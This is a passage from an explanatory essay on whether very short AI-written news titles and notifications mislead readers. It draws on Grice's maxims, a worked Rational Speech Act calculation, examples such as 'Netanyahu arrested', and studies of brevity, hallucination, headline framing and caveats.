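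One of Grice's examples is a reference for a student applying for a philosophy job. The teacher praises the student's English and regular attendance at tutorials, and writes nothing else. Since the teacher obviously knows more, the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. Grice also noted that a statement can be true while its implicature is false. Every word of the letter could be true even if the student were a brilliant philosopher.

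The AMD title works in a similar way. Readers assume the claim isn't limited to one shop, because an editor who followed the maxim of Quantity would have included such an important limit in the headline. Grice warned that a speaker who quietly breaks a maxim "will be liable to mislead". His theory concerns speakers who mean something by their words, and perhaps a language model doesn't, but that makes little difference to readers who see a publisher's name beside the title and assume an editor wrote it.

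The maxims can also conflict. In another of Grice's examples, a man planning a holiday asks where a friend lives and gets the answer "Somewhere in the South of France". The answer is less informative than he needs, so he concludes that the speaker doesn't know the town and would have to guess to be more precise. A vague but true summary also avoids guesswork, though readers may think nothing more definite is known.

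Researchers have since turned this reasoning into a calculation called the Rational Speech Act framework, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012. *Scalable pragmatic communication via self-supervision* (2021) sets it out in three steps, where u is the line, m is a possible meaning and P(m) is how likely that meaning seemed beforehand:

- A literal reader believes each meaning in proportion to how well the line fits it: L₀(m|u) ∝ fit(u,m) × P(m).
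- A writer prefers lines that would lead this reader to the right meaning, minus the cost of writing them: S₁(u|m) ∝ exp(α[log L₀(m|u) − cost(u)]). The number α sets how strong the preference is.
- A thoughtful reader works backwards from the writer's choice: L₁(m|u) ∝ S₁(u|m) × P(m).

Suppose a reader starts out thinking it equally likely that AMD is ahead across the whole market or in only one shop. The short line "AMD GPU tops Nvidia" fits both cases, while "AMD GPU tops Nvidia at a German retailer" fits only the shop. A literal reader of the short line would stay at 50 per cent for each. With α at 1 and no penalty for extra words, a writer who means the whole market always uses the short line, and a writer who means the shop uses it a third of the time. A thoughtful reader who sees the short line therefore puts the chance of a market-wide lead at 1 ÷ (1 + ⅓), or 75 per cent. If AMD is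 ahead only in the shop, the short line is literally true, but leaving out the retailer has made the false reading more convincing.

A four-word limit rules out the longer line, so both writers always use the short one, and a reader who knows about the limit stays at 50 per cent. A length limit therefore misleads readers partly because they don't know about it. In Google Discover, AI titles have appeared among publishers' own headlines, so readers can't easily tell whether missing words mean something or the writer had no room for them.

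Grice described two ways to cancel an implicature. One is to add a clause that rules it out, which is hard to do under a tight length limit. The other is to use the words in a context where the speaker clearly isn't following the usual rules. A reader who knows that a machine was limited to four words may draw fewer conclusions from what is missing, though this won't help if those words are false.

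### Well-known errors, word by word

Google's aim in Discover seemed to be to shorten headlines at all costs, even when they became incorrect, according to heise online's *Clickbait directly from Google*. But most of the best-known false lines have a true alternative that is just as short:

| Line shown to readers | Words | Possible alternative | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netanyahu arrested | 2 | Netanyahu wanted | 2 |
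| Luigi Mangione shoots himself | 4 | Mangione outburst outside court | 4 |
| Steam Machine price revealed | 4 | Steam Machine likely pricey | 4 |
| Qi2 slows older Pixels | 4 | 25W Qi2 barely faster | 4 |
| AMD GPU tops Nvidia | 4 | German shop: AMD outsells Nvidia | 5 |

According to Arab News' *International Criminal Court issues arrest warrants for Netanyahu, Gallant* (2024), the warrant made Netanyahu an internationally wanted suspect, so "Netanyahu wanted" is true, and it is two letters shorter than the false "Netanyahu arrested". It doesn't tell readers who wants him, but "ICC seeks Netanyahu's arrest" does so in four words. Some readers might still think that police everywhere had to arrest him, when the obligation applied only to the court's 124 member countries, which do not include the United States, Russia, China or India (Michigan Public, 2024). A two-word summary can't prevent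 every wrong inference, but it can avoid reporting an arrest that never took place.

The Mangione alternative uses only words from the BBC's alert, in their original order, so even a program that could only copy and delete words could have produced it.

Four words are enough to convey the main point of Ars Technica's 16-word headline, that the Steam Machine would probably be expensive. In early 2026 Valve had still not announced a price and blamed shortages of memory and storage, according to the consumer organisation Which?. In June, BeauHD (2026) reported the starting price in *Valve Prices the Steam Machine At $1,049*, about $450 more than a PlayStation 5. The four words "Steam Machine price revealed" were therefore false for more than six months and became true when Valve announced the price.

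9to5Google explained that 25-watt wireless charging under the Qi2 standard usually makes little difference to speed, but Google's title for the article claimed that Qi2 makes older phones slower. The two words "barely faster" would have given the right impression.

The AMD title is harder to repair. The Decoder's *Google AI rewrites news headlines for its Discover feed* prints the original headline, which has 15 words and ends "On Popular German Retailer". Adding "at a German retailer" to Google's title would double its length to eight words. A five-word title can name both the rival and the shop, but a four-word title has to drop one of them. "Shop sells more AMD" keeps the shop, and readers who know the market will guess the rival, but others won't know what AMD was outselling. Even the five-word title leaves out that the figures covered a single week. Google's "tops" could also mean that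 AMD's card was faster, a reading that "outsells" would have avoided without adding a word.

So the limit contributed to the AMD problem, and one more word would have helped a lot. In the other four cases, the limit left room for a true line. Such lines are easy to find after reading the story and learning which mistake to avoid, but a product has to find one for every new story.

### Can rewriting fix a misleading headline?

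Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What's Left Unsaid?* using MM-Misleading, their collection of 6,000 previews of human-written news. Each preview has a picture and a one-sentence headline, paired with the full article. The researchers took the previews from VisualNews, an existing collection, and chose subjects such as politics, crime and business. They kept only stories complex enough to make a reader ask why something had happened or what would follow.

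The researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 play the part of a reader to find the misleading previews. The model first described what it would conclude from the picture and headline, then from the article. It called the preview misleading if the article substantially changed or overturned its first impression, but not if it only added detail. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same previews independently. The two models agreed on more than 84 per cent of them, and the researchers discarded the rest. They then chose equal numbers of misleading and non-misleading previews, so the collection can't be used to estimate how often news previews mislead.

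In one example, the headline was "Members of the Turkish military stand guard in Istanbul's Taksim Square". A reader might think the soldiers were keeping order, but the article was about a failed coup by part of the army. Missing background of this kind accounted for 67 per cent of the misleading previews (an appendix gives 323 out of 500, or about 65 per cent). This broad category includes earlier events, key people, conditions and outcomes. Less common problems included hidden controversy, false impressions of scale, and misleading suggestions about cause or timing.

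The researchers then asked GPT-5 to rewrite the 500 misleading headlines in the test set, adding at most three words to each. It removed the misleading impression in 78 per cent of cases when it was free to change the wording, and in 54 per cent when it had to keep the original style and structure.

Pictures caused many of the failures. Another model sorted the previews by whether the text or the image was the main problem. Free rewriting worked for 88 per cent of the previews where it was the text, but only 46 per cent where it was the image. One headline said that the Ugandan gay rights activist David Kato "was murdered after winning an injunction" against a newspaper. The word "after" suggested that he had died because of the case, but police attributed the killing to a personal dispute. GPT-5's new headline reported the police account and activists' doubts about it, but a photograph of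 the newspaper still suggested the original explanation. The researchers generated a more suitable picture for 20 such cases, which solved the problem in 90 per cent of them. They suggest that newsrooms choose pictures more carefully, and don't recommend invented news photographs. Google's Discover cards also combine a title with a photograph, so even an accurate title could mislead beside the wrong picture.

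Knowing what readers will wrongly conclude from a headline seems to be much harder than finding words to prevent it. Given an explanation of the problem, four smaller, freely available models fixed 86 per cent of headlines on average, under the looser rules. The average fell to 41 per cent when they had to notice and explain the problem themselves before rewriting. In a further test, the researchers told models only that the preview was misleading, without explaining why, and the success rate was 17 per cent.

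The researchers trained a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to compare the impression a preview gives with the content of the article, then explain any difference. The resulting system, OMGuard, detected 88 per cent of misleading previews, up from 42 per cent before the training. When it had to do the whole task alone, it fixed 75 per cent of the headlines, up from 27 per cent, although its training didn't include rewriting. The length limit was the same before and after, so most of the original model's failures can't have been due to length.

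These figures call for some caution because models did the labelling, rewriting and marking. Three people checked the results and agreed with 94 per cent of the labels and 95 per cent of a sample of 100 rewrites, but they saw the model's verdict and reasoning before judging for themselves, which may have influenced them. Nobody measured what ordinary readers concluded from the previews. The tests of smaller models and OMGuard used only the 265 headlines that GPT-5 had already fixed under both sets of rules, so their success rates would probably be lower on the full set of 500. The 78 per cent figure covers the full set, so it doesn't have this problem.

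VisualNews was also built for research on captioning pictures, and the headlines that Li and colleagues print read like captions. A caption describes a photograph and doesn't have to summarise the article, so some of these previews may have been misleading only because the researchers treated captions as headlines. The printed examples are 11 to 22 words long, so three extra words are a modest addition, but they would take a four-word title to seven. The study is good evidence that a writer with a dozen words or more can usually avoid misleading readers, but it doesn't test whether a writer with only four words can.

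### Stories that do not fit

A sound summary has to be true, avoid misleading readers and tell them enough to be worth showing. Without the last condition, two or three words would be enough for any story, as in "News about AMD". With it, the minimum length depends on the story. Two words may be enough for the Netanyahu story, but the AMD story needs about five. A length limit causes trouble only for stories that need more words than it allows.

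Some complicated stories are easy to shorten. AI Forensics' text about the two clients can be summarized in four words, "One client tested positive," without accusing anyone. The summary can be vague because the source was vague on the same point.

Stories are harder to summarize in a few words when their facts support different conclusions. "Police: Kato killing personal" is an accurate account of what the police claimed, but readers would not learn that activists doubted it. "Gay rights activist murdered" is also accurate, but suggests the opposite, that he died for his activism. "Arrest in Kato killing" avoids suggesting either conclusion, but only by leaving out the disagreement over the motive. Whether that is good enough depends on how much a four-word summary has to tell people, and information theory can't settle that.

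Nobody has measured how many news stories can't be summarised in four words without misleading readers. GPT-5 failed to fix 22 per cent of the misleading previews, but that gives only a rough idea of the difficulty, since those lines were much longer and many of the failures came from pictures. If some stories can't be summarised that briefly, a product that has to show an informative four-word line for every story will sometimes mislead its readers, however good its model is. It could avoid this by showing the original text or no summary for those stories.

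## Do models make more errors when told to be brief?

Some stories can't fit into four words, however well they are written, and a tight limit might also cause models to make more mistakes. The experiments on this seem to contradict each other. In one, an instruction to answer briefly made most models more likely to present satire as fact. In another, a 50-word limit cut the share of summaries marked as unfaithful by almost a third. But the first experiment involved no summaries, and each summary in the second received a single verdict, however many statements it contained.

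### Errors per claim and errors per summary

One unsupported claim is enough to make a summary unfaithful, so a longer summary has more chances to fail. If each claim has the same chance p of being wrong, and one error doesn't make another more likely, the chance that a summary of n claims contains at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each claim in a five-claim summary has a 2 per cent chance of being wrong, the summary has a 9.6 per cent chance (1 − 0.98⁵) of containing an error. If a tight limit leaves room for only one claim, and the model gets that claim wrong 5 per cent of the time, then 5 per cent of summaries contain an error. The shorter summaries look almost twice as reliable, although each claim is two and a half times as likely to be false.

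If a phone condenses three alerts into one summary, with one claim for each alert and the same 5 per cent error rate per claim, 14.3 per cent of its summaries will contain an error. Errors may also matter more in short summaries, because a paragraph can get a minor detail wrong and still report the main event correctly, while a four-word line only has room for the main event.

### Questions based on satire

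The best-known evidence that brevity causes errors comes from *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests run by Giskard, a company that checks AI systems. The researchers turned stories from satirical websites and similar sources into serious-sounding questions in English, French and Spanish. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if the Rassemblement National party won the elections. In the paper's example of a bad answer, the model names Italy and describes a confidential agreement between the French and Italian leaders.

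The models had no source text, so they had to rely on what they had learned in training. The instructions asked for a brief answer, for example one "in a few words", for 446 of the test items and didn't specify a length for the other 430. Three of the tested models judged each answer by majority vote. Of the 17 models tested, 11 did significantly worse when told to be brief, with drops of up to 20 per cent, and the other six showed no clear change. GPT-4o and three Claude models were among those that got worse, while GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were not.

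In *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, Giskard's own account of the results, Dora (2025) argues that a good rebuttal needs space, so a model told to be brief must either make up a short answer or seem unhelpful by rejecting the question. But the test didn't require a full rebuttal, because the judges' instructions also allowed an answer that simply denied the event, such as "No such plan exists", or said the model knew nothing about it. The models had room for a correct answer but gave wrong answers more often when told to be brief, perhaps because they treated a request for a few words as a request for a name or a number.

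All 17 models date from early 2025 or before, and none were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Le Jeune and colleagues expected that reasoning models might fail differently, so the effect may be a different size in current systems.

It may not apply to summaries either. A model that summarises an article is given the facts, and most articles don't rest on a false premise. The closest parallel is a story whose main point is that something isn't true, such as the PCMag article that was summarised as "US reverses foreign drone ban". The model again has to avoid repeating a false claim, and it can easily leave out the denial.

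When a question contains no trap, brevity can make a model more accurate. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people, again without a source text. They split each biography into single claims and checked these against Wikipedia and then Google Search. In biographies of about 100 words, 94.5 per cent of the claims were supported, compared with 92.2 per cent at 200 words and 90.5 per cent at about 500 words. The short biographies also had fewer errors in total.

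The opening sentences were the most accurate, at 97 per cent. One possible reason was that an early mistake leads to later ones. To test this, Zhao and colleagues put false details into the opening sentences and let the model continue. The later sentences were no less accurate than before. The researchers concluded that the model first uses the facts it recalls most reliably, then turns to those it recalls less reliably. This explanation applies less well to summaries, because the article supplies the facts and the model doesn't have to recall more.

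Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, found a much larger benefit. Telling four large models to be brief raised their accuracy by 26 percentage points. However, Hakim tested only 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because small models had beaten large ones on them. Many changes to the instructions might have helped on problems chosen this way. The most relevant problems here are the reading questions, which come with a passage and had a ten-word limit. On those, the large models trailed the small ones by 23.5 percentage points without the limit and 24.3 with it.

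### A 50-word limit on summaries

In *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026) had models summarise 100 Arabic articles, first at any length and then in at most 50 words. Five models judged each summary against its article. They marked 7.20 per cent of the summaries with no length limit as unfaithful, compared with 5.04 per cent of those with the 50-word limit.

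Six models wrote the unlimited summaries, but only five wrote the limited ones, because the researchers left out Jais-70B, an Arabic-English model. Its absence doesn't explain the improvement, since excluding its summaries from the unlimited set raises that set's rate slightly, to 7.28 per cent.

The results look much weaker once we separate the judges. Each judge assessed 500 summaries by the same five models under each condition, and marked this many as unfaithful:

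| Judge | No limit | 50-word limit |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-70B | 67 | 11 |
| ALLaM | 16 | 16 |
| Claude | 6 | 3 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 5 |
| Jais-70B | 89 | 91 |
| All five | 182 | 126 |

The whole improvement comes from one judge, Llama-70B. The other four together marked 115 summaries as unfaithful in each condition. Llama-70B may have detected errors the others missed, or it may have applied a stricter standard to long summaries. Human checkers could have settled this, but the only human review was one researcher's informal look at about 100 outputs from each part of the project.

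Judges disagree in other studies too. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) had GPT-5.1 score how faithful answers were to their source documents, then had Claude Opus 4.7 score 220 examples using the same instructions. The correlation between the two models' scores was only 0.44, where 1 is perfect agreement. Levy and colleagues therefore trusted comparisons between systems more than the exact scores. In the Arabic test, even the comparison between long and short summaries depends on which judge we believe.

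Even if Llama-70B was right, the error rate per claim may not have fallen. Alotaibi and colleagues acknowledged that a shorter text has fewer places for errors. By the formula above, if the limit removed more than about a third of the claims, a fall from 7.28 to 5.04 per cent means that the error rate per claim rose. The researchers didn't count the claims, so we can't tell how many the limit removed.

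Fifty words is also a generous limit for a phone notification. It is more than twice the length of the BBC alert about Luigi Mangione and more than twelve times the length of Apple's summary of it. In 50 words, a model can keep the main point and its qualifications by dropping a side issue, which often isn't possible in four.

### Single-sentence summaries

Some of the highest error rates on record come from one-sentence summaries. In 2020, Joshua Maynez and colleagues at Google had people check one-sentence news summaries from several models of the time, and more than 70 per cent contained hallucinations.

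The models were trained on XSum, a collection of BBC articles. Its creators removed the opening sentence of each article and used it as the example summary, so a model had to reproduce that sentence from the rest of the text. But an opening sentence often contains a fact that the article doesn't repeat, such as a person's full name or the number of people injured. By Maynez and colleagues' standard, about three-quarters of the BBC's own sentences contained something that the remaining text didn't support. A model trained on these pairs learns to add plausible details, much as models trained on the dataset used by Do and colleagues learn to drop the scope of a claim. The high error rate therefore reflects the training data at least as much as the length of the summaries.

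Developers still use these old summaries to test whether newer models can detect hallucinations. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training a large model, includes 1,250 of them. According to the report, XSum summaries share much less wording with their articles than summaries in CNN/DailyMail, another news collection, so a model can't judge them by looking for matching words.

Newer models make far fewer errors on XSum articles, although small ones still make many. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) compares two of Meta's Llama models on three collections. The 1-billion-parameter model wrote unfaithful summaries for 70 per cent of the XSum articles and 64 per cent of those from CNN/DailyMail, whose example summaries are longer. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 25 and 17 per cent.

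Both models did worse on XSum, by 6 and 8 percentage points, but the articles differ as well as the summaries, so length may not be the cause. The choice of model made a much bigger difference, with the larger model's error rate at least 45 points lower than the smaller one's on each collection. The main model on Apple's phones, with about 3 billion parameters, is between the two in size, though Apple trained it specially for short summaries.

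The third collection, SAMSum, consists of chats like those in a messaging app. Both models did worst on it, producing unfaithful summaries for 83 and 30 per cent of the chats. Phone summaries may therefore contain more errors when they cover family conversations than when they cover news alerts, although the news errors attract the most attention.

There is less evidence about larger models. *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (2025) had models write headlines for articles from a set of about 30,000. Two professional journalists read a small sample and found subtle factual problems as well as faults of style. Their findings show that headline errors persist, but not how common they are.

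### The missing experiment

No experiment seems to have had the same models summarise the same articles at every length from a paragraph down to a headline, and counted errors per claim at each length. That would directly measure the effect of a short limit, and it wouldn't be difficult for a company that already grades hundreds of summaries before a launch.

Most existing studies of length don't test very short summaries. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) counts a summary of 100 to 200 words as short. *Zero-Shot Strategies for Length-Controllable Summarization* (2025) goes down to 25 words, but it examines whether a model keeps to the requested length. It also shows that asking for one sentence is a poor way to get a short summary. The model's one-sentence summaries averaged 50.3 words, while the sentences in its eight-sentence summaries averaged 22.

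Two studies come closer. Sclar and colleagues, who studied shortening sentences, found no significant loss of faithfulness. Huang and colleagues, who used a ten-word limit, found a significant loss only when they left the limit out of the instruction.

Brevity may have two opposite effects, which would help explain the conflicting results. It removes unnecessary claims, some of which would have been wrong, and this can explain why the short biographies were more accurate. It can also remove words that keep the main claim true, such as a denial, or make a model less likely to challenge a question's false premise, as in Phare. A limit of 50 words mostly has the first effect, because the model can still choose which details to drop. The second effect probably matters more as the limit approaches four words, but nobody has measured when it starts to outweigh the first.

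There is also no evidence here that length is the main cause of errors. The gap between the two Llama models is much larger than any difference linked to brevity in these studies, and AI Forensics' audit found that a smaller Google model invented fewer links than Apple's. Even 300-word AI summaries have missed the central event of a story, so more space doesn't guarantee accuracy.

### Details, conditions and conclusions

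Most of these tests check for false statements, so they would miss important omissions. *Telegraph English* (2026) gives a better idea of how often these occur. It rewrites documents in a compact code that other models can read, then tests whether a model can still answer questions about them. Of 4,081 questions about key facts, the model answered 187 correctly from the original but wrongly from the compact version. The texts behind those failures were compressed slightly more than average, to 0.53 of their original length compared with 0.59.

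Many of the lost details were dates, units and conditions. In one legal document, "30 calendar days" became "30D", which doesn't show whether weekends count. The short version isn't false, so it would pass a check of each statement against the source, but someone relying on it could miss a deadline.

Lost details can also change what a reader concludes. In *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (2026), a model judged companies positively or negatively after reading their annual discussions of results or transcripts of calls with investors. Models sometimes change their answers for no clear reason, so the researchers first had it read the same documents twice. Its judgement changed for 7.0 per cent of the written discussions and 5.7 per cent of the calls. When it read a summary instead, its judgement changed more than twice as often, whichever of four models wrote the summary. The summaries left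 out some of the relevant evidence or changed its emphasis. The reader was a model, so the effect on human investors could be larger or smaller.

### Political slant in headlines

A headline can also change a story's political slant. Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, studied this using Donald Trump's false claim, made in a September 2024 presidential debate, that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating people's pets. The researchers collected reports from news outlets across the political spectrum and asked five models to write headlines for the reports, varying the wording of the request.

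They then used a program to score each headline's political slant from left to right. The models significantly strengthened the original headline's slant in 3.0 per cent of cases and reversed it in 0.2 per cent. Gemini 2.0 Flash strengthened the slant most often, in 5.8 per cent of its headlines, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 least often, in 0.5 per cent. Having to write a headline rarely made the models more partisan, at least on this story.

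They were less reliable at telling readers that the claim was false. About 53 per cent of the headlines said so directly, and another 28 per cent implied it, for instance by calling the claim "debunked". The remaining 18.5 per cent contained no correction, a share that ranged from 13.8 per cent for Claude to 24.8 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick.

One of the uncorrected headlines was "Trump Renews Claim Haitian Migrants in Ohio Are Eating Pets". It is accurate, because he did renew the claim, but a reader who missed the debate may think the claim has some basis. Adding one word, "False", before "Claim" would fix this. As with most of Google's faulty titles, a better line would have fit.

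The 18.5 per cent figure is approximate because a program sorted the headlines by keywords, and its labels matched the researchers' about 79 per cent of the time. Some of the headlines it counted as failures barely mention the claim, including one about a mayor in another Ohio city managing a growing Haitian population. The researchers also didn't ask for longer summaries of the same articles, so we don't know whether the models would have corrected the claim more often in those.

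### What survives repeated rewriting

A news alert has often been shortened once before a phone's model shortens it again. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested many more rounds in *Lost Before Translation*. They wrote a 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries and asked Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash to pass on "the important parts" to another AI system. They gave the result back to the model with the same request, repeated this 100 times, and ran the whole process 100 times.

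The researchers set no length limit, but the article shrank to about 50 words. On average, 8.8 of the 26 details they tracked survived (34 per cent). The city's name always survived, and the cost of the project usually did. Quotations, hedges and the arguments of named people disappeared much sooner. In the original, a councillor who had voted against the plan warned that the budget was "likely to increase". About half of hedges like this were gone after one rewrite.

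No news story is rewritten 100 times before it reaches a phone, so the final figures overstate the problem. The early losses are more relevant, because a story may well be rewritten two or three times. Most of the damage happened within the first 20 rewrites, and hedges were among the first things lost. However, the experiment used only one model and can't separate the effect of a shorter text from the effect of repeated rewriting.

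Ghafouri and Ferrara then tested about 200 people, who read either the original article or a final version. Those who read the original answered 81 per cent of the factual questions correctly, compared with 42 per cent for the others, mostly because the final version no longer contained the answers. Of those who read the final version, 78 per cent knew how much the city would spend, but only 2 per cent knew how many jobs the project would create and 1 per cent could name the councillor who opposed it. Support for the project was about the same in both groups.

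These readers rated the final version as less informative, so they seem to have noticed that something was missing. In a separate test, people read texts about artificial sweeteners. Repeated rewriting had made the cautious texts more confident and the most confident ones more cautious, so the model didn't simply exaggerate. Readers found both kinds more credible after rewriting. For the cautious text, the average rating rose from 3.8 to 4.4 out of 7, although the rewriting had added no evidence.

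## What does a misleading headline do to readers?

The people in Ghafouri and Ferrara's experiment read a whole text, even if repeated rewriting had removed most of its details. Readers often only glance at a headline. Some read nothing else, while others go on to the article with an expectation of what it will say. Most of the research on both groups uses headlines written by people, so it is only indirect evidence about AI summaries.

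### Sharing without clicking

*Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) is the largest study of people who stop at the headline. S. Shyam Sundar of Penn State University and colleagues analysed more than 35 million public Facebook posts with links that people had shared between 2017 and 2020. People shared about 75 per cent of the links without opening them first. This was more common when a political story was extreme or agreed with the user's own views.

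Facebook's owner, Meta, also gave the researchers data from its fact-checking service, which had identified 2,969 of the links as leading to false content. People shared these links more than 41 million times without opening them, according to Penn State. Conservative users accounted for 77 per cent of those shares and liberal users for 14 per cent. But up to 82 per cent of the false links came from conservative news sites, so conservatives probably saw more of them.

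The study counts only links that people shared, so it doesn't show that three-quarters of people read only headlines. It leaves out people who read an article without sharing it and people who scrolled past. Some sharers may also have read the story elsewhere, such as on the publisher's own site. The data cover only Facebook, though the researchers expect similar behaviour on other social media, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research news service. People may open phone alerts even less often, since an alert on a lock screen is easy to read and dismiss, but Facebook sharing is weak evidence about that.

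### Readers who go on to the article

Someone who sees only a false headline has no way to discover the mistake. In *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2014) asked whether a headline that is true but emphasises a minor point can mislead even people who read the article below it.

Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* describes the two experiments. In the first, 51 students at the University of Western Australia read invented news stories about burglaries or deaths in natural disasters. Each story reported a slight recent rise and a larger long-term fall. Half the students saw a headline that matched the main point, such as "Downward Trend in Burglary Rate". The others saw one about the minor point, such as "Number of Burglaries Going Up". In a quiz afterwards, students who had seen the accurate headline averaged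 58 per cent, and those who had seen the misleading one averaged 46 per cent.

Both burglary headlines are five words long, so their different effects on readers came from the choice of fact, not the length. Like Google's "AMD GPU tops Nvidia", the misleading one was true of only a small part of its story.

Students more easily remembered whichever trend the headline had mentioned, but their conclusions remained sound, according to a *New Yorker* article quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014). The mismatch between headline and story was obvious enough for them to notice and allow for it.

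The researchers also tested opinion pieces, where the headline had no effect on memory. Overall, though, they report that misleading headlines affected readers' reasoning and what they intended to do. The effect on reasoning presumably came from the opinion pieces, since readers still drew sound conclusions from the factual stories.

The second experiment tested impressions of people. Another 47 students read invented crime reports, each with a photograph of someone involved, such as the culprit, the victim or the prosecutor. The headline and first paragraph focused on one of these people, but not always the one in the photograph. The students later rated the faces, and generally preferred victims and prosecutors to culprits. But they rated a victim's face more negatively if the headline had been about the criminal, and a criminal's face more positively if it had been about the victim. 5election's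 *How Headlines Change the Way We Think* (2015) points out that this happened even though the article and the caption both made clear who was in the photograph.

Google's Discover cards could easily create this kind of mismatch, since the title and photograph can come from different stories. If the title is about a suspect and the photograph shows someone else in the story, readers may direct some of their suspicion at the person pictured.

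### Why a headline can outlast the article

Ecker and colleagues give two reasons for these effects. A headline comes first, so it shapes what readers expect the article to be about and steers them towards one interpretation. Readers then struggle to update their memory when later details don't fit.

Readers can correct a first impression only if they notice that something is wrong with it. After the headline "Number of Burglaries Going Up", they can easily notice that figures showing a long decline contradict it. A headline that slightly shifts the emphasis of an argument gives them much less reason to reconsider. 5election therefore concludes that subtle misinformation does more damage than the blatant kind.

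The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it seems, because the obvious mismatches were in factual stories and the subtle ones in opinion pieces, so the type of article may explain the difference. The obvious mismatches also impaired memory, while the subtle ones did not. A better test would compare obviously and subtly slanted headlines on the same article.

Readers' suspicion may not last either. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes five experiments on headlines that open with a sensational word such as "Shocking!". Readers at first took the word as a sign of low-quality journalism and doubted the claim. Over time the doubt faded, and they became more inclined to believe the claim. Most of the faulty lines from Apple and Google were flat in tone, so readers had less reason to doubt them.

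### Larger experiments and null results

Ecker's experiments were small, and a larger study found weaker effects on people who read the whole article. In *Exaggerated and Questioning Clickbait Headlines and Their Influence on Media Learning*, Carcioppolo, Lun and colleagues tested 629 US adults in one experiment and 1,674 in another. Each person saw a headline that was accurate, exaggerated or phrased as a question, either alone or with the full article.

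The second experiment used three real news stories. One reported that air pollution in London had cancelled out the health benefits of exercise for people over 60. The accurate headline included the city and the age group, but the exaggerated one, "Pollution wipes out benefits of exercise, study suggests", left out both. Very short AI summaries often lose the scope of a finding in the same way. Participants answered three true-or-false questions about what the article said and three that required them to apply it to a new situation.

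Among people who read the whole article, the exaggerated headline lowered the average score by 0.19 points out of 3 on the first set of questions and 0.17 on the second. Each loss is about 6 percentage points, half the gap in Ecker's burglary and disaster stories. Across all participants, including those who saw only a headline, the losses were 0.37 and 0.39 points. This implies that people who saw only the headline lost about 0.55 and 0.61 points, so reading the article made up for roughly two-thirds of the loss. Carcioppolo and colleagues emphasise the loss that remained after reading. Some of the gap among headline-only readers was inevitable, because the accurate headlines contained answers that the exaggerated ones got wrong.

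The exaggerated headlines were not always shorter than the accurate ones. The exaggerated pollution headline had 8 words, compared with 13 for the accurate version. But for a story about removing HIV from mice, the exaggerated headline took 13 words to announce that researchers had eliminated HIV from living animals "for the first time". The accurate version, "Researchers eliminated HIV in 30% of test mice", left out the excitement and gave both the percentage and the species in 8 words.

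The first experiment used a *Cosmopolitan* article with the headline "White wine has a scary link to skin cancer". The research behind it had found a modest increase in risk. People who saw this headline and read the article did no better on the factual questions than people who saw the headline alone. With an accurate headline, reading the article raised the score by 0.73 points out of 3. But among those who read the article, people who saw clickbait headlines applied the information just as well as those who saw the accurate one.

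Neither experiment found that the headline affected how much people felt personally at risk. This matters because a reader can get a fact wrong without becoming more worried or changing any plans. People in the second experiment also listed their thoughts about the story, because the researchers expected those who thought about it more to learn more. The number of thoughts was not related to either the type of headline or the scores, so the experiments support the claim that headlines affect learning but not this explanation of how.

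Other tests have found no effect on memory. In one, 138 college students read articles on subjects such as wildfires and solitary confinement. The misleading headlines affected their conclusions about only one of three topics, stem cell research.

Smoak, Barideaux and Christ (2026), in *Framing the News*, tested headlines whose emotional tone clashed with the article. Participants read a positive or negative article about censorship under a headline such as "Censorship: Protecting Users from Harm". The clash did not lower comprehension among 143 students or among 191 people recruited online. The students even scored better when a negative article had a positive headline, but the online group did not. The headlines were probably too mild for a strong test, since only 26 per cent of the students rated their tone as the researchers had intended. They also differed only in tone, not in the facts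 they reported, so they are a poor model for factual errors such as "Netanyahu arrested".

Overall, the evidence suggests that a misleading headline does modest, inconsistent harm to people who read the full article and considerably more harm to people who don't.

### Words that express doubt

Short summaries tend to drop caveats and hedges. This would hardly matter if readers never noticed them, and a company might even have a reason to remove them if they bored readers.

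*Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) describes three experiments in which people read science news reports with and without caveats such as "Further research is needed to validate the results". Readers thought the researchers were more cautious when a report included a caveat, and they found it just as interesting and easy to understand.

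Journalists don't seem to be put off by caveats either. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) compared 996 press releases with 1,250 news stories. Journalists were no less likely to cover a press release that contained caveats. The odds that a news story qualified a claim about cause and effect were 9.5 times as high when the press release had done so, and the odds for advice to readers were 9.6 times as high. If one story in ten would otherwise have had a caveat, an increase of that size would raise the share to about half.

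These figures are correlations, so they don't prove that the press release caused the difference. Some subjects may call for more caution, whoever writes about them. But a journalist working from a press release, like a phone's model working from an alert, is unlikely to add a caveat that the source leaves out.

Length is therefore a bigger problem for caveats than loss of reader interest. The sentence about further research is eight words long, twice as long as Google's early Discover titles. A single hedging word would fit more easily, as in "Steam Machine likely pricey", but Bott's experiments used whole news reports, so they don't show whether people notice "likely" when they glance at a title.

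### AI summaries and buying decisions

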